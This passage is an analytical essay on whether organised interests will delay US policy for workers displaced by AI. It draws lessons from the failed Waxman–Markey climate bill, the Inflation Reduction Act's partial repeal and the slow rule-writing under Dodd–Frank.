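# The political economy of AI job displacement: how organised interests could slow the policy response, as they slowed climate policy and financial reform

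## The argument that policy on AI job losses will come late

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work that people are paid to do, and it may soon do much more. Economists call it displacement when a worker loses a job, or most of its paid tasks, because a machine or program now does the work. Governments can help displaced workers through unemployment benefits, wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have had to take a worse-paid job), retraining and advance notice of layoffs. These measures, and the taxes that pay for them, make up adaptation policy. Most of the measures are old, but it is uncertain whether legislatures would pass, fund and update them in time. Organised interests, meaning the firms, trade associations, unions and campaign groups that spend money and staff time on influencing policy, might delay them, as they delayed climate laws and the financial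 rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

The argument for expecting delay runs like this:

1. AI may displace workers quickly. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go and that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years.
2. Adaptation policy takes time even when nobody objects. A legislature has to pass a law and find the money, and then an agency has to write the detailed rules, hire staff and get payments out.
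3. The people who would pay are few, organised and well aware of what they stand to lose. The people who would gain are many, and most of them do not yet know who they are, because they still have their jobs.
4. So opponents turn up early, beneficiaries turn up late, and policy lags behind the need for it.

Amodei's forecast is far from the consensus. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay of May 2026, compares it with a survey in which economists expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. The claim about payers and beneficiaries also needs qualifying, because who pays depends on the tax. A handful of large companies would pay a levy on the use of AI models, but millions of employers, most of them small, would pay a payroll tax. It would be much less accurate to describe the opponents of a payroll tax as few and rich.

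### The comparison with climate policy

The comparison with climate policy supports two different claims. The same-actors claim is that the organisations and donors that fought climate policy will also fight adaptation policy for AI job losses. The same-position claim is that different organisations will delay it because, like fossil fuel firms, they are few, rich and facing concentrated costs. Opposition from an AI developer with no record on climate could support the same-position claim but count against the same-actors claim. Lobbying disclosures and donor lists can settle whether the actors are the same. The same-position claim is harder to test because almost any wealthy opponent could be said to fit it, so it should count as confirmed only where such firms opposed a measure and the measure then stalled.

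In an essay in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, a researcher on energy workers draws four lessons for AI policy from energy and climate policy. A small chance of catastrophe can justify strong precautions. Communities accept big projects, including data centres, when they have a say and benefit from them. Governments can put part of an industry's profits into a permanent public fund, as Alaska and Norway did with oil. Governments should also plan for displaced workers before the jobs disappear, with wage insurance, wider health coverage and training tied to growing industries. Researchers designed many such policies for the energy transition, but at the federal level these are now "gathering dust". The researcher asks whether the same will happen to AI policy.

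Bauer and Wagner, writing for the commentary site Project Syndicate, compare building AI infrastructure with the shift to green energy. Both need trillions of dollars up front and threaten to displace workers. AI threatens programmers and financial and legal staff, while the energy shift threatens blue-collar workers in fossil energy. Bauer and Wagner want governments to make reskilling a priority in both cases. They also suggest that few people will sympathise with a laid-off investment banker, while whole election campaigns have run on working-class grievances. If they are right, white-collar workers may get less sympathy than coal miners did.

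Neither essay argues that lobbying will cause the delay. The Resources author instead says that AI companies have for years asked the federal government to step in, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) have both called for a public wealth fund. Firms do not usually volunteer to bear a concentrated cost. But a policy memo commits a company to little, and its response to a particular tax in a particular bill would be much better evidence. AI companies may also become less generous later. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a preprint of May 2026, links AI's enormous computing needs to a growing concentration of capital, which gives technology firms a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee.

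### Why ten firms can outweigh 100 million people

Suppose a rule would shift $1 billion from 100 million people to ten firms. Each person would lose $10 and each firm would gain $100 million, so the firms would have much more reason to lobby. A firm that spends $5 million on lobbying and raises the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points gains an expected $10 million. A citizen has only $10 at stake, and spending $10 on lobbying would have no visible effect. If the others defeat the rule, she keeps her $10 whether she helped or not. She therefore does nothing, and others in her position do nothing for the same reason.

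This is the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous and first set out in full in *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965). His later entry for a dictionary of economics, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), explains that someone who acts alone for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while in a group of a million she gets a millionth. Ten firms can also bargain over who contributes what, and each will notice if another drops out. If one member has far more at stake than the others, it may pay for the lobbying by itself while the rest contribute nothing, so an industry with one or two very large firms need not agree on a budget.

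The same arithmetic applies in reverse when ten firms each pay $100 million into a fund worth $10 a head. But a worker who has just lost her job to AI could gain thousands of dollars from a decent benefit. Olson nevertheless says of the unemployed that "they are nowhere organized for collective action." He argues that large groups hold together only through selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions could make membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations collected dues out of the rebates that members got from farm cooperatives. People without jobs have no employer to make membership compulsory and no workplace where they meet every day.

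Unions could act for workers before they lose their jobs, but few people in the jobs AI is likely to affect belong to one. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), just under 6% of US private-sector workers are union members, and the more exposed a job is to AI, the less likely its holder is to be a member. Brookings researchers call this "the great mismatch".

Olson's logic applies to organising, but voting takes almost no effort, and politicians care about votes as well as donations. Free Systems cites two pieces of research suggesting that job losses sway far more voters than the number of people out of work. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that swings in economic conditions shift more votes than the people directly affected could cast. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later proposed that this happens because voters judge the economy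 by how people like themselves are doing, including neighbours and friends. A diffuse group can therefore win without an organisation if the issue has enough salience, meaning that voters care about it when they judge politicians. Organised interests have their biggest advantage on matters that few voters follow, such as the wording of a tax clause.

### Why voters may reject a reform that would help most of them

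A useful reform can fail without any lobbying. Suppose a reform would leave 60 of 100 voters $1,000 better off and the other 40 $1,000 worse off. If everyone knew which group they were in, it would pass by 60 to 40. But suppose 49 voters know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that 11 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each of the 51 then has about a 22% chance of gaining $1,000 and about a 78% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of about $569. All 51 vote no, and the reform fails by 51 to 49.

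*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) illustrates this with 40 certain winners and 60 unsure voters, of whom 20 would gain and 40 would lose. Everyone in the example is rational, unafraid of risk, and aware that a majority would end up better off. Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, business opposed opening markets, but governments imposed it, and business then became its firmest defender.

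Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. In a second example of theirs, everybody expects a small gain, so the reform passes, but 70% turn out to have lost. The losers then know who they are and can repeal it. When voters reject a good reform, however, nobody learns anything, and the next vote goes the same way. This difference creates the bias towards the status quo. Antonio Ciccone's later comment, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that a reform, once adopted, also draws people into the activities it rewards, and these people will vote to keep it, so getting a law passed may be the hardest part.

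The formal model fits retraining surprisingly well. A worker in a shrinking industry must first pay a fixed cost, θ, and only afterwards discovers her personal cost of switching, c. She switches if c is smaller than the wage gap between the new industry and the old one, w₁ − w₀. Paying θ makes sense if

p(w₁ − w₀) − pm − θ ≥ 0,

where p is the chance that her cost turns out smaller than the gap and m is the average cost in those cases. An accountant who enrols on a nursing course is in much this position: she has to pay for the course before she learns whether she can do the job.

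The same uncertainty makes insurance more attractive, however. Suppose 100 workers each pay $200 into a fund that gives $2,000 to each of the ten who lose their jobs. On average nobody gains or loses, and anyone who dislikes risk should vote for the fund because no one knows who the ten will be. Once the ten are known, the other 90 have a reason to stop paying. Uncertainty about who will benefit therefore only partly explains why policy lags. It makes the beneficiaries hard to organise and may turn them against retraining schemes with uncertain results, but it ought to make wage insurance easier to pass before the layoffs than after them.

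### Veto points and policy drift

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal. Examples include committees, courts and the filibuster, which lets 41 of the 100 US senators block most bills. A Wilson Center paper describes American policymaking as "littered with veto points" and traces this partly to the strength of Congress, which slows rapid or dramatic change. Because opponents need to win at only one stage, a bill with an 80% chance of surviving each of five independent stages has only a 33% chance of surviving them all.

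The same obstacles protect programmes that already exist. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005) discusses the political scientist Jacob Hacker's argument that large US programmes are extremely difficult to abolish because so many people can block the attempt. But a programme can weaken without being abolished. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker) defines drift as a change in a policy's effects caused by failure to update it as circumstances change. For example, if a weekly benefit is capped at $500 and inflation is 3.7% a year, after ten years without a new law the cap will buy only about $348 worth of goods in today's money. Because no legislator has voted for a cut, voters have nobody in particular to blame.

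Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the idea of drift to challenge the view that American social policy had stayed stable since the 1970s. Most programmes had survived attempts to cut them, but households had come to carry more of the risk themselves. Galvin and Hacker add that drift has become more common amid gridlock and polarisation, the sorting of opinion along party lines so that politicians lose support if they compromise. AI could also produce drift. Legislators designed unemployment benefits for factory workers on modest wages, and a low ceiling on payments replaces only a small part of a displaced lawyer's salary.

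### Measuring delay

"Late" can mean several things, and a country may be quick in one respect and slow in another.

| Measure | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment delay | Wide recognition of the problem | A law that addresses it |
| Implementation delay | The passing of the law | The law working in practice |
| Reversal | The law in force | Its repeal, weakening or lapse |
| Policy drift | A change in circumstances | An update, if one ever comes |

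Five dates are enough to compare laws: when the problem was widely recognised, and when the law was proposed, enacted, put into operation and weakened. Not every proposal has all five. The Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009, for example, was never enacted. The Dodd–Frank Act on finance passed in 2010, but agencies then had years of rule-writing to do.

Recognition is the hardest of the five to pin down. Brookings draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who held that a bad condition becomes a "problem" in politics only when enough people believe it must change. Bill Gates suggested a tax on robots nearly ten years ago, but AI's effect on work was barely on the US policy agenda until 2026. Measuring the delay from Gates's suggestion makes Congress look very slow, while measuring it from 2026 makes it look as though Congress has hardly had time to act. The later date seems fairer for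 AI, since one famous man's suggestion is not wide recognition, but past cases need to be dated just as strictly.

How much a delay matters also depends on how much a policy response is needed, and the evidence from late 2026 points to a real but limited effect of AI on jobs, more through hiring than through layoffs. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of these, about a fifth (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026), though some employers may be using AI as cover for having hired too many people. Studies of who finds work are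 more informative. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose old ones faster. The rate at which people leave unemployment has fallen since mid-2023, and Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute at most about a third of that fall to workers in highly exposed occupations. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, though interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer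 of 2026.

### Other explanations of delay

Some commentators would not call a slow response a failure. Mises Wire's *AI, Creative Destruction, and the Politicization of Economic Change*, from an institute that promotes free-market economics, treats intervention as the danger. It argues that no official knows which occupations AI will end or create, so firms have to find out by trial. If AI lets six employees do the work of ten, an order to keep all ten raises costs and ties up people whom growing firms could use. The article's main example is China, where regulators have reportedly warned technology companies against cutting jobs as they adopt AI. This is a serious objection to freezing jobs in place, but a much weaker one to unemployment benefits or wage insurance, which let the firm go from ten workers to six and help the other four while they look for something else. The article treats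 an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to seek ways of assisting displaced workers as the same kind of intervention, but offers no separate argument against such help.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, accepts that governments should act but thinks they lack workable ideas, which would leave lobbyists with little to block. His test is whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce a proposal as a draft bill tomorrow, and he finds that the main proposals fail it. A universal basic income is unpopular and leaves people dependent on a government that could stop paying. A guaranteed share of computing power appeals to no large group of voters. Steering AI towards assisting workers goes against the way developers are building it, and legal barriers to its use would put a country at a competitive disadvantage.

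Leicht wrote before the proposals of 2026, and his explanation, a lack of ideas, looks weaker now. By June of that year Brookings could list better unemployment insurance, taxes on AI use, public wealth funds and several other ideas, though it called the result "a soup, not a plan". His explanation also always fit sweeping reforms better than modest ones, since raising a benefit ceiling or requiring notice of layoffs takes no new theory of society. Several modest bills of this kind are before Congress. If they stall too, a lack of ideas cannot be the main reason.

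Free Systems offers a third account: American politics reacts to economic shocks rather than preparing for them, and the AI shock has not arrived. In a poll the essay cites, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. The author expects a real backlash once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. The author admits that the two-point threshold is arbitrary. In the meantime, the essay recommends better measurement and automatic triggers, which start a benefit when a statistic crosses a set level, so that help does not have to wait for a new law.

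This argument has considerable merit, and it does not require anyone to act in bad faith. But it relies on the unemployment rate to signal job losses, which the rate could fail to do. In November 2026, the rate fell even though employers cut jobs, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. If AI mostly works by leaving posts unfilled, many of those it harms will be graduates who never got a first job and older workers who gave up searching. The unemployment rate might then rise by two points very late or not at all, and a policy trigger tied to it would be equally late or never activate. A trigger tied to the share of people in work, or to how long unemployed people take to find a job, would be more likely to activate in time.

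## The Waxman–Markey climate bill and the laws that followed

The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have put a legal limit on US greenhouse gas emissions. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress passed no climate law of comparable size until 2022, and it repealed much of that law in 2025. When a bill fails after companies spend heavily against it, it is hard to know whether the money made a difference, but Waxman–Markey is a rare case in which somebody tried to measure the effect.

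### How the bill would have worked

Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two Democratic representatives, introduced the bill in May 2009. Its core was a cap-and-trade scheme, in which the government would set a yearly ceiling on emissions (the cap), issue permits up to that ceiling, and let companies buy and sell them. According to *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014), covered emissions had to fall 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, 42% by 2030 and 83% by 2050.

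Trading permits shifts emission cuts to the plants that can make them most cheaply. Suppose two power plants emit 100 tonnes each, and the government gives each plant 75 free permits, each covering one tonne. The first plant can cut emissions for $10 a tonne, the second for $50. If both cut 25 tonnes, the total cost is $1,500. But if permits sell for $28, the first plant can profit by cutting 50 tonnes and selling its 25 spare permits to the second, which keeps emitting 100 tonnes. Total emissions still fall by 50 tonnes, but the cuts cost $500. The first plant earns $700 from the sale, $200 more than it spent on the cuts. A limit on pollution can therefore make a polluter richer, and whether it does depends largely on how many free permits the polluter gets.

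The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected a permit to cost about $28 in 2020. In *The Estimated Costs to Households* (2009), it calculated that the government would give away 83% of permits in 2020. About half of the permits' value would go to businesses and 30% fairly directly to households. Net of what they got back, households would pay an average of $175 a year, and the poorest fifth would gain about $40. These figures leave out any benefit from slower climate change.

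The bill also offered help to workers who lost their jobs because of the cap. According to CBO's *H.R. 2454 American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009* (2009), they could have received 70% of their old wage for up to 156 weeks, along with training and most of the cost of keeping their health insurance. This was generous by American standards but a tiny part of the bill. It would have cost $4.2 billion over nine years, about half of one percent of the $846 billion in revenue that CBO expected over the decade. The money was to come from permit auctions, so the programme depended on the cap and failed with it.

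### From the House to the Senate

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, notes that 44 Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it. If four of those Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed in the House.

The Senate was harder because supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Some Democrats from states that produced coal and oil, or relied on coal for electricity, were certain to vote no, so the sponsors had to find Republicans. One of them, Lindsey Graham, joined the effort in November 2009. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown won Ted Kennedy's former seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. Graham pulled out in April. On 22 July 2010, the Senate's leaders gave up without putting a bill to a vote.

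### How two economists put a number on the lobbying

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019) that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

They first worked out which companies expected to gain or lose. Companies' own statements are a poor guide, since a firm may exaggerate its losses to win concessions, so Meng and Rode used market prices. From May 2009 to the end of 2010, people could bet on the website Intrade on whether the US would establish a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. A winning contract paid $1 (after rescaling), so a price of 40 cents meant that traders put the chance at roughly 40%. If a company's shares tended to fall when the contract rose, investors presumably thought the bill would hurt it. Meng had set out the method in his 2014 paper, where the basic equation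 is

r = γΔθ + n + ε.

Here r is the return on a company's shares over two days, Δθ is the change in the contract price, n is the shares' normal return given how the market moved, and ε is noise. The method estimates γ, the percentage change in the company's value if the bill went from impossible to certain. Suppose the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents and a company's shares do 0.3% worse than normal. Then γ is −0.3% divided by 0.10, or −3%, and a company worth $10 billion would lose $300 million if the bill went from impossible to certain. One such episode is weak evidence, so the method uses many trading days. In the 2014 paper, Meng put the total loss to listed companies at about $150 billion, roughly 1% of their market value.

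The next step was to add lobbying records, in which US lobbyists have to disclose their clients, their fees and the bills they worked on. Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on Waxman–Markey, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Companies with more at stake spent more, whichever side they were on. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from Rode's research institute, adds that the expected winners outspent the expected losers. According to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, the biggest spenders were General Electric ($53.7 million) and the Californian utility PG&E ($49.7 million) among the expected winners, and FedEx ($35.8 million) and Boeing ($27.7 million) among the expected losers.

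Finally, Meng and Rode estimated how lobbying spending affected the bill's chances, using a game-theoretic model in which companies compete to raise or lower them. The model assumes that a company keeps spending until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of expected benefit. For example, a company with $100 million at stake would stop when an extra $1 million would shift the bill's chances by only one percentage point. The economists could therefore use a company's stake and spending to infer how effective it thought its lobbying was. With an estimate for each side, they could set all lobbying to zero and recalculate the bill's chances.

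Those who stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those who stood to gain. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. In *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019), Meng and Rode said that opponents may have been better at organising, at gathering information on the bill's consequences or at lobbying on related issues, but that they could not tell from the data which of these mattered most.

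The $60 billion figure comes from multiplying the 13-point drop in the bill's chance of passing by the climate damage the bill would have avoided. Gabbatiss reports that the economists started from $467 billion in avoided damage, and 13% of that is just under $61 billion. The $60 billion is an expected loss, and it counts damage to the whole world, most of which would fall outside the United States.

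### How far to trust the estimate

The betting market was small. According to Meng's 2014 paper, only 143 people traded the contract, for a total of $190,000, and a single buyer took 38% of the contracts. But Meng found similar losses on days when neither of the two largest traders took part. The bill promised free permits to manufacturing sectors that spent more than 5% of the value of their output on energy, and Meng found that shares in companies just above that threshold did about 6% better than shares in companies just below it. Investors had evidently read the bill, so copycat trading or random noise is unlikely to explain the results.

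The finding that losers lobbied more effectively is less certain. In the 2014 paper, Meng found no statistically significant difference between the returns to lobbying for winners and for losers. His later paper with Rode used a different model and did find one. An earlier version of that joint paper estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chances by up to 12 points, at a cost of $45 billion. The later version put the effect at 13 points and the cost a third higher. But the 13-point estimate depends on the difference between the two sides. If winners and losers had been equally effective, the winners' larger budgets should have raised the bill's chances.

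Expected losers also did not always oppose the bill. Ford, one of the study's expected losers, publicly backed it. Duke Energy, another, belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that had campaigned for cap-and-trade. A company in this position may lobby for a bill while seeking better terms for itself, and it would be odd to count its lobbying spending as an attempt to kill the bill. The expected winners included Chevron, so the conflict was not simply between oil companies and everyone else.

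The model covers companies listed on the stock market, which accounted for about 86% of lobbying spending on the bill, but it leaves out private companies and advocacy groups, including some of the most determined opponents. Koch Industries, for example, is privately owned, and its owners funded Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group that Skocpol places among the leading forces against limits on carbon. The model also leaves out advertising, protests and donations to candidates. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites research by Gao and Huang showing that members of Congress who receive large contributions from carbon-emitting companies are more likely to cast climate-sceptic votes, though this may be because companies give to politicians who already agree with them.

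The 13-point figure is therefore a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. Even if it is exactly right, lobbying was not the main reason the bill failed. The model gives the bill a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and 58% with it, so lobbying accounts for less than a quarter of the risk.

### Other reasons the bill died

Skocpol does not think the recession can explain the bill's failure in the Senate, as many environmentalists claimed. The House passed Waxman–Markey in the middle of the slump, and Congress passed an equally sprawling health reform in March 2010. A better economy would still have helped, because voters cared most about jobs in 2009 and opponents told them that the legislation would destroy jobs and raise energy bills.

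Others blamed President Obama for putting health reform first, which Skocpol also finds unconvincing. Obama helped round up House votes for the climate bill months before he did the same for health reform, and the climate bill moved faster in 2009. When its supporters asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff told them to "get me some Republicans". A speech by the president probably wouldn't have won any Republican votes.

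The filibuster is a much stronger explanation. The bill might have won a majority in the Senate, but it could not get 60 votes once Republicans had united against it. Before then, John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had repeatedly co-sponsored bills to cap emissions, and bipartisan groups of senators had backed such bills in 2003, 2005 and 2008. In the summer of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at local meetings about both the climate bill and health reform, and Republican politicians had growing reason to fear challengers from the right. By 2010, not one Republican senator would support any version of cap-and-trade. Polarisation made the filibuster a greater obstacle, because a 60-vote rule matters much less when a dozen members of the other party are open to a deal.

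Skocpol also attributes the bill's failure to weak support outside Washington. Health reformers had spent heavily on a network of state-level groups that pressed Congress from the left. Climate reformers put most of their effort into advertising and into bargaining with companies through the US Climate Action Partnership. They gave industry leaders reasons to support the bill, but ordinary voters had little reason to defend it when opponents attacked it.

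Her comparison is useful because both bills came before the same Congress, under the same president and during the same recession. But it covers only two cases, which differed in more than grassroots support. Health reform did not threaten the main industry of any Democratic state, and it passed the Senate on Christmas Eve 2009, before Brown's election, with 60 votes, all from the Democratic caucus. Local organisers might have persuaded some wavering senators, but it is much less clear that they could have persuaded a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal state, to vote for a cap on carbon emissions.

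Each of these explanations is compatible with lobbying. Lobbying is easier when 41 votes can block a bill, and a public campaign against "job-killing" taxes makes it safer for a senator to do what a local employer wants. Meng lists the loss of the sixtieth vote, the priority given to health and the rise of the Tea Party as causes alongside lobbying. The BP oil spill of April 2010 happened in the same period, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of lobbying from that of other events.

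### Conflict at home or free-riding abroad

Economists often explain weak climate policy by a problem between countries rather than within them. Suppose an emissions cut costs a country $10 billion and brings $50 billion in benefits worldwide, but only $5 billion of those benefits fall inside its borders. The country is better off leaving the cut to others. If every country reasons this way, none cuts emissions, although all would gain from a general agreement. This is the same collective action problem that keeps citizens from organising.

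In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the main obstacle to climate policy is domestic conflict rather than free-riding between countries. Climate policy creates winners and losers inside each country, and in their view a government acts when the winners have the upper hand, whatever other countries are doing. They reviewed the historical record, using data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence. If free-riding were the main obstacle, we could learn almost nothing about job losses from climate policy, because a country that pays benefits to its own displaced workers keeps nearly all of the good it does.

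Their case rests on two predictions they draw from the free-riding theory, according to a critical reply by Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), *Comment*. The first is that governments will match one another's efforts, and the second is that they will do nothing until a treaty stops others from free-riding. If governments do neither, the theory looks wrong.

This test is not decisive. Suppose that burning less coal also saves the country in the example above $6 billion in hospital bills. The cut then brings it $11 billion in benefits and costs $10 billion, so it will make the cut without a treaty, whatever its neighbours do. But it will skip other cuts that would be worth making for the world as a whole. Free-riding can therefore reduce how much governments do even if it does not stop them from acting. It can also give domestic opponents an argument. Critics of Waxman–Markey argued that American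 cuts would be pointless unless China and India made cuts as well.

Still, Aklin and Mildenberger's account fits the events of 2009 and 2010 better. The key senators came from states with coal and oil industries to protect, companies lobbied in proportion to their own gains and losses, and the sponsors spent most of their effort on deciding who would get the permits. These were conflicts over who pays, and adaptation policy will involve many such conflicts.

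### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 avoided most of this conflict by paying people to cut emissions instead of charging them for emitting. It offered tax credits for wind and solar farms, nuclear plants, batteries, electric cars, heat pumps and the factories that make clean-energy equipment. Its sponsors estimated that these were worth about $370 billion over ten years. Taxpayers in general bore the cost, while the companies and households that benefited could estimate how much they would receive. Under the 2009 bill, many of those who would have had to pay could estimate how much they would lose.

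Democrats also passed the Inflation Reduction Act by a different route, budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. They and their independent allies had 59 senators when the climate bill failed in 2010 but only 50 in 2022, when the vice president broke the tie. A permit scheme that regulated emissions would have been very hard to fit into a budget bill, so choosing subsidies helped Democrats get round the filibuster as well as industry opposition. It is impossible to say how much each of these advantages contributed to the act's passage.

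| | Waxman–Markey bill | Inflation Reduction Act |
|---|---|---|
| Problem widely recognised | 1992 | 1992 |
| Proposed | May 2009 | July 2022 |
| Enacted | Never | August 2022 |
| In operation | Never | Mostly from January 2023 |
| Weakened | Not applicable | July 2025 |

The date of recognition is 1992, when the US ratified the United Nations climate convention, though it could also be 1988, when the subject first reached the front pages. Either way, the enactment delay was at least 30 years. The implementation delay was only months for many of the tax credits, because the tax authorities already knew how to pay them. The reversal took less than three years.

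In July 2025, Congress passed President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut many of the energy credits to help pay for tax cuts. Supporters of the original act had hoped the credits would survive, especially because much of the new factory investment went to districts with Republican representatives. Antonio Ciccone's argument that reforms create their own defenders also suggests that the credits should have survived. In March, 21 House Republicans had signed a letter asking their colleagues to preserve them. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so nearly all of the signatories must have supported it.

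But the cuts were uneven:

| Credit | Who received it | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Car buyers | Ended it on 30 September 2025 |
| Heat pumps, insulation, rooftop solar | Homeowners | Ended it on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Developers and utilities | Required a start by 4 July 2026, or operation by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear power and battery storage | Utilities and developers | Kept it into the 2030s, with limits on foreign suppliers |
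| Carbon capture | Oil, gas and industrial companies | Kept it |

Households lost their credits within six months. Wind and solar developers got a year to start building, after Republican senators from states such as Iowa and Alaska pushed for softer terms, and the Senate dropped a proposed new tax on their projects. Oil companies kept their credit for carbon capture. Olson's theory of organisation would predict roughly this order, with scattered consumers doing worst. Party loyalties would predict it too, because Republicans had long favoured nuclear power and carbon capture, and Trump had campaigned against wind power and electric cars. The wind and solar industries were well organised and had money at stake in Republican districts, but they could only soften the repeal and still lost most of what they had.

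Time may have been part of the problem. Many of the announced factories were not yet open by mid-2025, so the people who would have worked in them did not yet have jobs to defend. By contrast, when the Affordable Care Act, the health reform of 2010, faced its most serious repeal attempt in 2017, millions of people already had insurance through it. The repeal failed in the Senate by one vote.

Yet the Inflation Reduction Act also extended larger health insurance subsidies until the end of 2025, and these lapsed on schedule. More than 20 million people received them, and Democrats had forced a 43-day government shutdown largely to save them. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act had needed to win a vote to repeal it in 2017, but the larger subsidies would expire unless Congress voted to extend them. Whether beneficiaries can protect a policy seems to depend heavily on what happens if Congress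 does nothing.

By late 2026, the deadline for starting wind and solar projects under the original credit terms had passed. Projects that began in time can still claim the credits if they finish within about four years, so the act will keep paying for construction until around 2030. Projects started after the deadline qualify only if they are running by the end of 2027. The act's one direct charge on polluters, a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations, had not taken effect when the 2025 law postponed it until 2034.

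### What carries over to job losses

In 2009, the proposed help for displaced workers depended on revenue from a cap that powerful companies had reason to fight, and it was lost with the cap although hardly anyone had campaigned against the help itself. A wage insurance scheme funded by a tax on AI use would face the same risk. Funding the scheme from general taxation would give AI companies less reason to oppose it, but it would then have to compete with other spending.

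UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* describes Meng and Rode's proposal to keep the levy but reduce opposition by directing more free permits to the companies that would otherwise lobby hardest against the bill. The equivalent for AI would be to exempt or compensate the companies with the most to lose from the tax. This might well work, but it would leave less money for workers. Waxman–Markey already gave away most of its permits, and the sponsors' attention to industry did nothing to build the public support that Skocpol found missing.

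Other parts of the comparison are weak. The climate bill threatened workers in coal and heavy industry, among others, so their representatives had reason to oppose it. Adaptation policy, by contrast, is meant to help the workers whom AI threatens. Politicians who wanted to protect local jobs would have been inclined to vote against the climate bill in 2009, but the same aim might lead them to support wage insurance.

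The harm from job losses is also much easier to see than the harm from emissions. Carbon dioxide does its damage over decades and across the world, and no flooded homeowner can trace the water to the Senate's failure to pass a climate bill in 2010. A layoff happens on a known date and in a known place, to someone who can name the employer and write to a representative. That should make job losses more salient than emissions and give adaptation policy a better chance. The advantage is weaker if AI mainly reduces hiring, because a graduate whose job was never advertised can't point to a date or an employer, and has no former colleagues to protest with.

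Adaptation policy may well meet weaker resistance than climate policy did, but even a short delay can defeat its purpose. Waxman–Markey would have run for nearly 40 years, so a law passed two years later could have made up much of the lost ground with steeper emissions cuts. But a displaced worker in most US states gets at most 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefits. If Congress takes two years to pass something better, she may have spent her savings, sold her house or taken a much worse job by then.

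## Writing the rules of the Dodd–Frank Act after 2010

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis. President Obama signed it on 21 July 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 and one day before the Senate's leaders gave up on a climate bill. But the act left many of its details to federal agencies, and two years later they had finished fewer than a third of the rules it required.

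The act created an agency to protect borrowers, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and a committee of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. It required stricter supervision of large banks and tighter control of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a loan. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and got them with the help of three Republicans. One was Scott Brown, whose election had deprived the Democrats of their sixtieth vote. He backed the bill after negotiators agreed to let banks keep small stakes in investment funds.

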